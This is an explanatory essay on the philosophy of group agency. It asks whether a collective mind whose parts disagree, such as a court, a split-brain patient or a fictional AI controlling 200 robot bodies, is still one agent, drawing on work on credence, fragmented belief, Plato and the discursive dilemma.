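# Can a collective mind disagree with itself, and is it then still one agent?

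## What are an agent, an opinion and a disagreement?

Philosophers of group agency study whether a collection of thinking parts, such as a court or a company, can have beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. A collective mind is a system whose parts can each form opinions and which may also have opinions as a whole. Those parts are its members, such as the judges of a court, the bees of a swarm or the running copies of one AI model. Members often disagree, and it is unclear what this implies about how many agents there are.

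In ordinary cases, it is easy to tell one agent from two. A woman who is torn over whether her brother lied to her about a debt is one person, however long she goes back and forth. Two friends who disagree about whether he lied are two people. Now imagine a mind with 200 bodies, some of which believe that the brother lied while the rest believe that he did not. It resembles the woman because by hypothesis there is one mind, but it also resembles the friends because the opposed opinions are in different heads. We can't settle whether it is one agent by counting opinions, since the same pair of opinions could occur in all three cases, or by counting heads, since we don't yet know whether each head has a mind of its own.

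### Agents and opinions

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed an account of group agents with Christian List, explains agency using the example of a robot. To reach its goal in different situations, the robot has to register what each situation is like and adjust its behaviour. Its internal state must change with what its sensors detect, and that state must then guide its action from start to finish. A robot whose goal is to stand fallen bottles upright on a table qualifies as an agent if it detects a fallen bottle, moves to it and adjusts its grip when the bottle rolls. It does not qualify if it just swings its arm at fixed intervals and occasionally rights a bottle by luck.

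An agent is a system that has goals and representations of the world, and acts on its goals based on those representations. Even a detailed map of a coastline is not an agent, because it has no goals. An agent does not need language or consciousness, and its representations do not need to be in one place, so a collective could be an agent.

An opinion is a kind of representation. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a chapter on Bayesian epistemology, adds that belief is in some sense purely representational, since attributing a belief to someone describes how she takes the world to be, but not how she feels about it or how good her reasons are.

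An opinion can be a full belief or a degree of confidence. Full belief is all or nothing, so the woman either believes that her brother lied or she does not. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who may assert both that Vienna is the capital of Austria and that it has more people than Budapest, but has a higher credence in the first claim.

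A credence of 0.5 can look like a mind divided down the middle. It is nothing of the sort. On the standard theory, a coherent person's credence in a claim and her credence in its denial add up to 1:

credence(p) + credence(not-p) = 1

If the woman has credence 0.5 that her brother lied and credence 0.5 that he did not, her credences are consistent. She has one opinion of middling strength, the same attitude she has to a fair coin's landing heads. She would be in conflict if she had credence 0.9 that he lied and credence 0.9 that he did not, because she would then have two strong opinions that cannot both be true, and her credences would add up to 1.8. Someone who bet on such credences would pay 90 pence for a ticket worth £1 if he lied, and another 90 pence for a ticket worth £1 if he did not. She would spend £1.80 and collect exactly £1, whether or not he lied.

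### Conflict, indecision and competing wants

When people say that someone is torn, they may mean that she believes both a claim and its denial, that she is undecided about the claim, or that she wants things she cannot have together. These conditions are easy to confuse, but only the first is a conflict of opinion.

On the all-or-nothing picture of belief described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who suspends judgement believes neither p nor not-p. Indecision therefore involves no conflict between beliefs. The entry allows that believing both may be psychologically possible, but does not name that state, because most theorists agree that nobody ought to be in it.

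Worsnip's *What is (In)coherence?* offers a way to tell the two states apart. He holds that attitudes are jointly incoherent when it is in their nature that anyone who holds them together, and is fully aware that she does, is disposed to give up at least one. Suppose the woman notices that she has been believing both that her brother lied and that he did not. If Worsnip is right, she will feel a pull to drop one of the beliefs. If she notices instead that she is undecided, she has no belief to drop, and she may look for bank statements or leave the matter open for the rest of her life without any fault in her thinking.

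A person can have competing wants without having contradictory opinions, because wants are not true or false. The woman may want to confront her brother and also want to keep the peace at Christmas. Her beliefs can still be entirely consistent, and she can correctly believe that she will not get both things she wants.

A disagreement about what to do forces a choice in a way that a disagreement about what to believe does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor who has to choose between surgery and medication for a patient. Her colleagues all agree that the two treatments are equally good. She can suspend judgement on which is better, but while she deliberates, the patient is going without surgery. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, but can only perform an action or not perform it. For simplicity, the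 entry treats a dispute over an action as a dispute over a claim of the form "we should do this", though somebody still has to decide what to do.

The difference matters more for a collective than for an individual. The woman has one body, so she cannot both go to the family dinner and stay away. A mind with 200 bodies can send half of them north and half south. It may do so because it holds a single opinion, that the thing it is looking for could be in either direction. Divided behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a mind with many bodies has divided opinions.

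### Does a disagreement need two holders?

Ordinary definitions of disagreement require two parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two individuals disagree about a claim, in the most straightforward sense, when one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgement. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, quote the philosopher John MacFarlane's version, in which there is a proposition "that one party accepts and the other rejects". MacFarlane remarked that what disagreement is is so obvious that philosophers have written little about it.

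Psychologists have mostly adopted the same idea and measured disagreement as the gap between two people's beliefs. If Alex gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and Sam gives it 0.3, they disagree by 0.4. Oktar and his co-authors tested whether people judge disagreement by this gap. They had 238 adults in the United States rate three claims about religion, morality, politics or science on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and then say how far they disagreed with 12 characters whose views were spread along the same scale. The gap helped predict their answers, but the predictions improved markedly when the model also included how far the participant's own view lay from the midpoint. So people's everyday judgments of disagreement depend on more than the distance between two opinions. But the experiment always paired a participant with somebody else, so it didn't test whether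 anyone would call the same gap a disagreement if both opinions belonged to one person.

In *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence*, Worsnip (2019) gives a more useful definition for that purpose. Roughly, two people disagree when they hold attitudes that it would be incoherent for a single individual to hold. This is wider than what he calls disagreement in a narrow sense, which requires them to believe inconsistent propositions. Suppose one friend has credence 0.6 that the brother lied and the other has credence 0.9. Neither need believe anything inconsistent with what the other believes, but they still have something to argue about. By the wider definition they disagree, if only mildly, because nobody can coherently have both credences in the same claim at the same time.

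Worsnip tests whether two people disagree by imagining both attitudes in one person. The test shows whether the opinions conflict, but not whether they already belong to the same holder, so we can treat the number of holders as a separate question. In this sense, a disagreement is a conflict between opinions on the same question that no one could coherently hold together, and we would have to assume separately that it needs two holders.

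The assumption that a disagreement needs two holders is natural but contested. Bondy (2020), in *Deeply disagreeing with myself*, says that disagreement between people obviously exists, whereas disagreement within one person is "another matter", though he goes on to defend the idea. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, treats it as a commonplace that we often disagree with our own past or present selves. If every disagreement needs two holders, any conflict of opinion inside a collective means that it contains at least two opinion-holders, but if one holder can be enough, the conflict alone doesn't establish how many there are.

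Even under the strict assumption, a collective can have opinions at two levels. Member disagreement occurs when members hold conflicting opinions on the same question. A group-level contradiction occurs when the opinions of the collective as a whole cannot all be true together. Member disagreement does not prove that there is a group-level contradiction. For example, a court of three judges can split two to one and still issue a judgment that contains no contradiction.

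### The ancillary mind

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) develop the example of the mind with 200 bodies in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. They take the idea from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A sophisticated computer, Aleph, orbits a planet and stays in constant contact by satellite with ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots on the surface, numbered A1 to J20. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this an ancillary mind. They assume for the sake of argument that computers can think and be conscious in a broadly human way, and that consciousness depends on how a system functions and processes information.

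At one extreme, Aleph does all the processing. The robots send it raw signals from their cameras and microphones and move as it directs. There is then presumably one mind, with many eyes and ears. At the other extreme, the robots do all the processing, and there are presumably 200 minds. Aleph is not a 201st, because it only relays the robots' messages, as a telephone exchange relays calls.

Disagreement is easy to describe when either Aleph or the robots do all the thinking. If Aleph does it all, two cameras may send it pictures that do not match, but cameras have no opinions, so Aleph simply has conflicting evidence, as a person does when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. If the robots do it all, two of them can disagree as the two friends do. The hard cases are in between, where each robot processes enough to form its own opinions but Aleph's processing also shapes what they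 all think and do. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that in some of these cases there may be no definite number of minds.

One of their examples shows how the definitions apply. Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots represent the flowers as 50% blue, and four represent them as 70% blue. (A robot that represents the field as 50% blue is not in two minds about it. The 50% describes the flowers, and the robot may be quite certain of it.) This is member disagreement, and there are several things that Aleph might do with it. It might go with the majority and represent the field as 50% blue. It might take a weighted average:

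(16/20 × 50%) + (4/20 × 70%) = 54%

Or it might adopt a credence of 0.8 that the field is 50% blue and 0.2 that it is 70% blue, which turns the robots' disagreement into uncertainty in Aleph. None of these results contains a contradiction. If Aleph's representation is the opinion of the whole system, the group contradicts itself only if Aleph holds outright both that the field is 50% blue and that it is 70% blue.

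Plans can conflict too. Robot A1 may form a plan to pick one flower while a plan to pick another arrives from Aleph. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that each plan might carry a strength, so that a plan with strength 3.4 beats one with strength 2.6, whether it came from the robot or from orbit. A1 and Aleph could agree on every fact about the field and still have conflicting plans. This is the same kind of conflict the woman had over Christmas, except that the competing aims are in different places.

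### Agents, subjects and persons

The question "How many are there?" has no answer until we say what we are counting. So far we have counted minds, but the word "mind" covers several things. An agent is a system that acts on goals in the light of representations. A conscious subject is a being that has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be it. A person, in the sense that matters here, is a being with a certain moral standing, who can make a promise or be the victim of a killing. Schwitzgebel and Nelson show why the number of persons matters by asking questions about their robots. How many people die if someone destroys the whole system? If A3 utters a promise, has A3 promised, or have all of them? If A3 jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, has one person died at another's command, or has one person given up something like a limb?

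In healthy adult human beings the three counts nearly always agree, so we seldom separate them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that, for sophisticated human-like systems, the number of minds generally matches the number of persons, though they note that this has been disputed. In other cases the counts differ. The robot that rights bottles is an agent, but few people would call it a subject or a person. A company pursues goals and keeps track of its markets, but whether it has conscious experience is a separate question, and not everyone answers no. Schwitzgebel has argued that it is not unreasonable to credit the United States with a stream of consciousness of its own. A system that is one mind as a whole may also have parts that are minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention the possibility of an ancillary system with 202 minds, one for each robot, one for Aleph and one for the entire system.

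The question of how disagreement affects the count is mainly about agents, because the definition of an agent ties opinions directly to action. If A3 and Aleph disagree about the flowers, what A3 does next depends on which opinion steers it, and one can investigate that by looking at how the system works. Counting conscious subjects on the basis of the same disagreement would also require a theory of consciousness, and counting persons would require a view about what gives a being moral standing.

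## Can one person disagree with herself without being two?

The simplest way to disagree with yourself is to change your mind. Suppose the woman who suspects her brother is fairly sure in January that he lied about the debt, but decides in March, after seeing a bank statement, that he did not. Her two opinions conflict because nobody could coherently hold both at once, but she holds them at different times. Bondy and Godden (2021), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on disagreement, accept that people who change their minds disagree with their past selves in a clear enough sense.

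This kind of conflict needn't involve any fault in her thinking. Say that her credence in January is 0.8, so that she thinks it four times as likely that he lied as that he did not. She also thinks that a statement like this one is eight times as likely to turn up if he told the truth as if he lied. When it does turn up, the standard rule for revising credences tells her to multiply the odds:

4:1 × 1:8 = 4:8 = 1:2

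Her credence that he lied falls to 1/3. She could have done the same calculation in January if somebody had asked her what such a statement would show. Her January and March selves therefore agree about how to read the evidence, and differ only because the later one has seen more of it.

The person seems to be the same agent before and after seeing the bank statement. Even the robot that sets bottles upright has to change its representations as the bottles roll. If a conflict between earlier and later opinions were enough to make two agents, anything that learned from experience would be more than one agent.

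Some changes of opinion have nothing to do with evidence. A tired teacher may give an essay a lower mark at ten at night than she gave it that morning, having learned nothing new about it. It is then less obvious which opinion she should trust. Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, asks whether a change of mind that we expect in ourselves deserves the same attention as a disagreement with our peers. But the teacher still has only one opinion of the essay at a time, and whether someone can have two at once is a harder question.

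### Jane and her husband's pockets

Coliva (2019) argues in *Disagreeing with Myself* that a person can disagree with herself at a single time, and that this tells us something about what belief is. Her earlier book, *The Varieties of Self-Knowledge*, gives an example of this kind of conflict, which McGlynn (2019) reprints and discusses in *Suspicious Minds*. Jane sincerely tells her friends that her husband Jim is completely trustworthy, yet she searches his pockets when she does the laundry and lingers over his incoming messages when she dusts his laptop. After a psychoanalyst friend tells her about Freud, Jane realises, with some shame, why she has been searching. She now thinks both that she believes Jim is unfaithful and that he is not.

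Thoughts of this form usually sound absurd. "I believe that it is raining, but it is not" could be true of somebody, but it is hard to see how she could sensibly think it of herself. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. Coliva holds that Jane's thought is still legitimate, because Jane has two kinds of belief.

Jane's suspicion is a belief as disposition. It shows in what she does, but she did not arrive at it by weighing evidence, she can't directly control it, and nobody can hold her rationally responsible for it. Her trust in Jim is a belief as commitment, which depends on a judgement about the evidence and for which she is responsible. Coliva (2019), in *Précis*, a summary of the book, adds that a disposition may be unconscious, whereas a commitment involves being able to accept criticism, or to criticise oneself, for not living up to it. Jane discovers her suspicion much as a neighbour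 might, by noticing what she keeps doing. She doesn't discover her trust that way, because it is her considered answer to the question of whether Jim is faithful.

Coliva explains self-deception as a conflict between these two kinds of belief, which removes one reason to divide the self-deceiver in two. Ordinary deception needs a deceiver who knows the truth and a victim who does not. *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* explains why it is hard for one person to fill both roles, since a victim who knew the deceiver's plan would not fall for it. Coliva's account does not need a deceiver, only a tendency and a judgement that Jane acquired from different sources.

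But Jane may not really have two opinions. McGlynn asks why we should count both states as belief, when the word might work like "jade", which names two different minerals. Tamar Gendler calls an automatic response that falls short of belief an "alief", and if Jane's suspicion is an alief, she has one belief and an automatic response that conflicts with it. Coliva replies that the two kinds of state overlap, because someone with a commitment also has at least some of the behavioural tendencies that go with the matching disposition. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose automatic reactions and decisions suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel has written elsewhere of "in-between" belief, and if that describes Jane, she has a single mixed attitude to Jim's fidelity, where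 Coliva sees two attitudes. The three accounts give Jane two beliefs, one belief, or something in between, but none of them requires her to be two people.

### Can she do it knowingly?

Jane's commitments are consistent with each other. Coliva thinks they have to be, at least as far as Jane is aware of them, because nobody can knowingly hold two incompatible commitments. To show this, Coliva supposes that Jane wants to stay dry and can do so only by opening an umbrella. If Jane is committed to the belief that it is raining, she must see herself as bound to open the umbrella, and if she is committed to the belief that it is not raining, as bound to keep it closed. She can't bind herself to both, so in taking on one commitment she gives up the other.

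McGlynn objects that a belief about the weather does not by itself settle whether Jane should take an umbrella, since that also depends on what she wants and whether she has another way to stay dry. He agrees that knowingly holding both commitments would be deeply irrational, but is surprised by the claim that it is impossible. Promises give a further reason to doubt the argument. A man who has made two promises, to be in Leeds at noon and to be in York at noon, is bound by both, though he cannot keep both. If incompatible promises can bind one person, Coliva needs to explain why incompatible beliefs can't.

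Bondy thinks that nothing about belief rules out knowingly holding beliefs that cannot rationally go together. He also thinks that a person can be in deep disagreement with herself. Robert Fogelin introduced that term in 1985 for disagreements that argument cannot settle because the two sides start from conflicting frameworks and don't share a view of what counts as a reason. Bondy thinks that one person can have two such frameworks for interpreting and reasoning about the world. For example, a geologist who grew up in a strict faith might still accept both the authority of scripture and the methods of her trade. If she asks herself how old a canyon is, she may find two answers and no third standard for choosing between them.

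Bondy also classes such conflicts as peer disagreements. In the usual sense, two people have a peer disagreement when they are roughly equally good at judging a question but reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A person should count as her own peer, since she has the same ability on both sides of the conflict. Bondy considers four possible responses to deep disagreement with other people and argues that if they are sometimes rational there, they are sometimes rational within one person too.

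Worsnip's account of incoherence is compatible with Bondy's answer. The disposition to drop one of two clashing attitudes can go a long time without taking effect, just as a fragile glass can go years without breaking. The geologist may feel pressure to give up one of her beliefs every time she looks at the canyon and still fail to give up either. She would be irrational, but we wouldn't need to posit a second person to describe her.

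### Two maps of Princeton

Many people hold conflicting opinions for years without noticing. Fragmentation is the view that a believer keeps her opinions in separate bodies of information and uses each of them in some situations and not in others. The standard example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) described what he used to believe about Princeton. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north–south, then the angle between them is at least

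90° − 20° − 20° = 50°

and they can't be anywhere near parallel.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how a man with these beliefs might behave. When somebody asks him which way is north as he walks along Nassau Street, he points at right angles to the street. When he is on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to get to the other.

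Egan objects to treating Lewis's three beliefs as a single inconsistent list, because the list does not explain what Lewis does. Someone who relied on an impossible picture of Princeton might give up or choose directions at random. Lewis acted sensibly, using one consistent picture when he was on the street and a different consistent picture when he was by the tracks. Egan takes up Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas, from which the person chooses a map for the occasion. Both of Lewis's maps show the street and the tracks as parallel, but they run east–west on one map and north–south on the other. He can therefore rely on their being parallel wherever he is.

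To predict what someone will do, we also have to know when he uses each map. A man who had the same two maps as Lewis, but used each one when Lewis would use the other, would point in different directions. Knowing where he is isn't enough either, because he may use both maps at once. Egan adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of a student called Ron, who plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice on how to play. Ron relies on one set of beliefs about chess to choose his moves and another to give advice.

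A person may update one map without updating the rest. In a case Egan heard from a friend, the power fails during a thunderstorm and the television goes dark. The friend thinks he may as well check his email and goes upstairs to turn on the computer. When nothing happens, he slaps his forehead. He knew that computers need electricity and that the power was out, but he did not put the two together when deciding what to do.

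Such divisions can even be useful. If you have a bad way of forming beliefs and can't get rid of it, it helps to keep the beliefs it produces separate from your other beliefs. Egan also suggests that a philosophy student who becomes convinced that causation doesn't exist may do well to confine that belief to the seminar room and keep relying on her ordinary beliefs when she plays billiards.

However, a serious weakness of fragmentation is that it can account for any behaviour if we may posit a new fragment whenever someone does something surprising. Such an account only redescribes what she did. Egan treats this as an urgent problem for anyone who accepts fragmentation. One proposed remedy is to require that the fragments match real divisions in how her mind stores information. We need the same restraint when counting the minds in a collective, since we could just as easily posit a new mind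 for every awkward action.

Lewis's two maps fairly clearly belonged to one man. They shared much of their information, and he used both to get around the same town. When he noticed the conflict, he resolved it without having to negotiate with anybody. He concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west, which neither map showed. But Egan does not claim that every fragmented believer is one subject. He can imagine one agent having the body by day and another by night, and he thinks it would be hard to say exactly where the boundary between one subject and two falls.

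### Mere inconsistency?

Someone could accept everything about Lewis's maps and still deny that he disagreed with himself. An atlas that gives two different heights for the same mountain on different pages contains a mistake, but it does not disagree with itself. Perhaps Lewis was only inconsistent, and we call this disagreement because we imagine two people, each with a map.

The objection is right about some inconsistencies. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also believe, since she knows that all authors make mistakes, that at least one sentence in it is false. These beliefs can't all be true, but she doesn't both accept and reject any single sentence. A person also doesn't disagree with herself when she merely fails to use what she knows. Egan's example is Lucille, who can't tell you the name of the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" if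 you ask whether it was Gretl. She can use the information on one occasion and not on the other, but she never thinks the name is anything else.

Lewis's case is different because he had opposed answers to the same question. If someone had asked him on Nassau Street whether the street ran east–west, he would have said yes. On the train he took the tracks to run north–south and the street to run parallel to them, which implies that the answer is no. He was ready to act on each answer in the setting where he held it. Lewis wrote of "disagreements between the fragments".

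Two people can disagree without arguing or having met. A farmer in Peru and a dentist in Oslo disagree about life after death if one believes in it and the other believes there is none. So if conflicting opinions are enough for a disagreement, Lewis disagreed with himself, even though his fragments did not argue and neither contained any opinion about the other. If the word also implies two parties who could each answer for a view, he only had conflicting opinions, but he was still one person on either usage.

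### Plato's argument for parts

The opposite view is very old. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that a person in conflict must have more than one part. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites.
3. A thirsty person sometimes wants to drink and refuses to drink at the same time.
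4. So she has at least two parts, one that urges her to drink and another that holds her back.

Socrates then tells a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from the harbour when he noticed some corpses lying beside the executioner. He wanted to look at them, but he was also disgusted with himself and turned away. For a while he struggled and covered his face. Then he gave in, ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursed his eyes and told them to take their fill of the lovely sight. Socrates concludes that anger can fight against appetite and must therefore be distinct from it, which gives him three parts of the soul, namely reason, anger and appetite.

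In Book X, Plato extends the same principle from thirst and disgust to belief. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who has measured it and found it straight. He argues that the part of the soul that trusts the measurement cannot be the part that accepts the appearance, because one thing cannot hold opposite beliefs about the same object at the same time.

The principle that begins the argument is hard to deny, but it is weaker than it looks because it only rules out opposites "in the same respect". Socrates himself discusses a spinning top that stays in one place. It stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference, but it is still one top. Similarly, Leontius may be a single man who regards one sight in two respects, wanting to look because he is curious and wanting to turn away because looking is shameful.

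The claim that wanting and rejecting are opposites also has a gap. Nobody can both want a drink and not want one, because not wanting is just the absence of wanting. But a person can want to drink and also want to abstain, and people often have pairs of desires that cannot both be satisfied. Similarly, nobody can both believe that the stick is straight and fail to believe it, but it does not follow that nobody can believe both that it is straight and that it is bent. To rule that out, Plato would also need to assume that believing a claim always drives out belief in its denial. That assumption is in doubt in the cases of Jane, the geologist and Lewis.

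Even if we grant Plato his parts, they may not be agents. He describes a man who stands still while moving his hands and head, and nobody supposes that the man's hands have a point of view. Yet Plato often describes the parts of the soul as if they were people who give orders or rebel. A Yale dissertation, *The Divided Self* (1990), defends a version of this idea in which parts of a self can interact much as persons do, and uses the limits of the comparison to explore how they still belong to one person. But conflict alone is not enough to support this picture. Leontius addresses his eyes as if they were a disobedient servant, even though they have no aims.

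### Parts that are not agents

Donald Davidson gave a more modern reason for dividing the mind. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he observed that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. This is ordinary between two people. If I want you to come into my garden, I may grow a beautiful flower there, and you may come in because you long to see it. My wish caused your longing but was not a reason for it. Davidson thought that something similar happens within a single irrational person. A man's wish that a claim were true may cause him to believe it, although the wish is no evidence for the claim. To explain this, Davidson supposed that the mind has partly independent structures, each fairly rational within itself, and that a state in one can cause a state in another, as my wish caused your longing.

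Davidson modelled the divided mind on two separate people, but he did not take the comparison all the way. His parts overlap and may share most of their beliefs. He drew the boundary between them where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, and he said explicitly that a part need not contain a little agent. In later work he placed a boundary between any two obviously conflicting beliefs. He described these boundaries as aids to describing irrationality, and said that the person does not find them by introspection. On this view, a contradiction in Jane's beliefs implies that her mind is partitioned, but not that the parts are agents.

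A small calculation shows how little the contradictions themselves tell us about the parts. Suppose that a man holds ten pairs of contradictory beliefs: he believes that his brother lied and that he did not, that the canyon is ancient and that it is not, and so on. Suppose too that the pairs are independent, so that he could consistently take either side of each one. We want to sort the twenty beliefs into two consistent parts. For each pair, we have to choose which part gets the positive belief and give the other part its denial. With two choices for each of ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do this. But we have counted every division twice, because it makes no difference which part we call A and which we call B. The number of different divisions is therefore

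2¹⁰ / 2 = 2⁹ = 512

If these contradictions showed that the man was two agents, we would have 512 equally good accounts of who they were. For example, the agent who thinks that the canyon is ancient could be the one who distrusts the brother or the one who trusts him. A belief that nothing contradicts could belong to either agent or to both, so adding just one such belief brings the total to 1,536. We would also be assuming that there are exactly two agents, which the contradictions do not establish.

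Evidence about which beliefs Lewis used together narrows down which maps we should attribute to him. Any two of his three beliefs are consistent, so logic alone would allow a map on which the street runs east–west, the tracks run north–south, and the two meet at a steep angle. We leave that map out because Lewis never used it to find his way.

### The divided brain

In split-brain patients there is independent evidence of a physical division. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. If such a patient looks straight ahead and an experimenter briefly flashes a picture to one side, the information goes to the opposite hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

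Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested such patients in the 1960s. When they flashed a picture of an object on the left, a patient would typically say he had seen nothing, while his left hand felt among hidden objects and picked out the matching one. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had received no information about the snow, and he had come up with a reason that fitted the information it had.

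P.S.'s two hemispheres had different information but did not disagree, since a chicken and a shovel were both good answers. Sperry's patients come closer to disagreement, because what the patient said and what his hand did suggest opposite answers about whether he had seen anything.

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter concludes from such findings that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she calls the two thinkers L and R, after the hemispheres. She argues that a person must be able to think of herself as the object of other people's thoughts, as you do when you feel embarrassed in front of somebody. To do that, she must be able to tell herself apart from them. We ordinarily do this through our bodies. Each of us feels the position of only one body from the inside, and only that body moves directly when we intend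 it to. L and R share a body, so neither can use it to tell itself apart from the other. Schechter says R could no more feel shy in front of L than in front of her own left hand. Since L and R cannot treat each other as separate people, they can only live as parts of one person.

Schechter herself states a simpler reading of split-brain cases, on which there was only ever one mind. Split-brain patients say "I" of everything they do. A patient may ask why she did something, or say that she didn't mean to, but she never says that the other one did it. If there are two thinkers, it is strange that the one who talks has not noticed the other. Schechter replies that we should expect this if two thinkers share a body. Each would sometimes find itself doing things it had not intended, but so do people struggling with addiction, and they ask what is wrong with them without concluding that somebody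 else is inside. Her reply seems right, but it means that we would expect patients to say "I" on either reading, so the fact that they do doesn't favor either.

*Unity and Objectivity* (Hurley 1994) describes experiments in which Justine Sergent showed split-brain patients two numerals at once, one to each hemisphere, under conditions that prevented them from passing information across by facial expressions or movements. When she asked whether the numbers were the same or different, the patients did no better than chance, whichever hand they answered with. When she asked which number was higher, they found the task very easy and were highly accurate. These results are baffling at first, because if 7 is higher than 6, they cannot be the same number. In a third task, patients who were comparing sizes could also indicate, well above chance, when two numbers were equal. An hour later, Sergent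 asked the same-or-different question again, and they still could not answer it.

Sergent suggested that the hemispheres exchange information about the numbers' relative size but not their identity. Hurley sees a further possibility, that a patient's consciousness is partly unified and partly divided, so that neither "one" nor "two" is quite the right answer. She notes that Sergent made no claim about consciousness and that some of the information may be unconscious.

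In 2017, Yair Pinto and his colleagues published support for the one-mind reading in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, a study of two split-brain patients. The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and say where, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. According to the classic findings, they should have been able to answer only with the hand or voice controlled by the hemisphere that received the information. But they could not compare things across the midline. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the patients had one consciousness with two streams of perception. Because the study had only two patients, and the brain can reorganise in the years after an operation, the study does not show that Sperry's patients also had one mind.

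If Schechter is right, and each thinker has its own aims and acts on them, then a split-brain patient is one person who contains two agents. Her evidence is that information fails to cross between the hemispheres and that each can direct a hand without information from the other. This would be equally good evidence for two thinkers if the two had never disagreed.

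## Can a group whose members disagree hold one view?

It is unclear whether a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, but each judge on a court clearly has her own mind. We don't know whether the court also has a view. Courts usually combine their judges' opinions into one judgment by majority vote, which works well unless the questions before them are connected.

### The retrial case

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes an appeal before three judges. The law requires a retrial if the first trial relied on inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the defendant to confess. Either fault is enough, and if there was neither, there is no retrial. The judges vote as follows:

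| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Judges A and B each find a different fault and want a retrial, while Judge C finds no fault and does not want one. Each judge is consistent, but if the court adopts the majority's answer to each question, it holds that there was no fault of either kind and that the defendant must still have a retrial.

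The contradiction arises because a different pair of judges forms the majority each time. B and C outvote A on the evidence, A and C outvote B on the confession, and A and B outvote C on the retrial. No judge is in all three majorities, so none of them holds the court's full set of opinions. A group can either follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its opinions consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma.

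Not every split has this effect. If B agreed with A on everything, the majority answers would be yes, no and yes, which are consistent even though C still disagrees.

A group can also contradict itself when its members agree. This can't happen in a single round of majority voting, because if all the members give the same consistent answers, the majority does too. But it can happen over time. Suppose a village club votes unanimously in January that its hall is safe. In June, after reading a surveyor's report, the members vote unanimously that it is unsafe, but forget to cancel the January resolution. A hired caretaker, working from the January minutes, keeps renting out the hall for weddings, while the club moves its own dinner to the pub. The members have never disagreed with one another, but the club has two conflicting resolutions in force and is acting on both.

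### Why no voting rule is safe

We might hope to avoid the problem with a better voting rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In the version that Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes from their later work, there are four:

1. The rule works for every combination of members' opinions, as long as each member is consistent and answers every question.
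2. The group's opinions are always consistent, and it too answers every question.
3. All members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
4. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

Majority voting with an odd number of members meets all of these except the second. Under the theorem, no rule meets all four once the questions are logically connected, as in the retrial case.

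The retrial case shows why. The answers "no inadmissible evidence", "no forced confession" and "retrial" each have exactly two backers. By the third condition it doesn't matter who the backers are, and by the fourth it doesn't matter which question they are answering, so the rule must treat all three answers alike. If the rule accepts all three, we get the contradiction we started with. If it rejects all three, we get another contradiction, because the court has to answer every question and so must hold that the evidence was inadmissible, the confession was forced and there should be no retrial.

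The argument extends to larger courts. If we add one judge who finds both faults and wants a retrial, and another who finds neither and doesn't want one, each of the three answers gains one backer. They again have equal support, at three out of five. Adding more such pairs covers every larger odd number. An even number of judges can split equally on whether the confession was forced. "Yes" and "no" then have the same support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

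The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside. If each judge is certain of her answers and the court averages their degrees of confidence, it gets 1/3 for inadmissible evidence, 1/3 for a forced confession and 2/3 for a retrial. Those numbers are coherent for someone who is sure that the two faults didn't both occur, but the court still has to either order a retrial or refuse one.

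### Ways out

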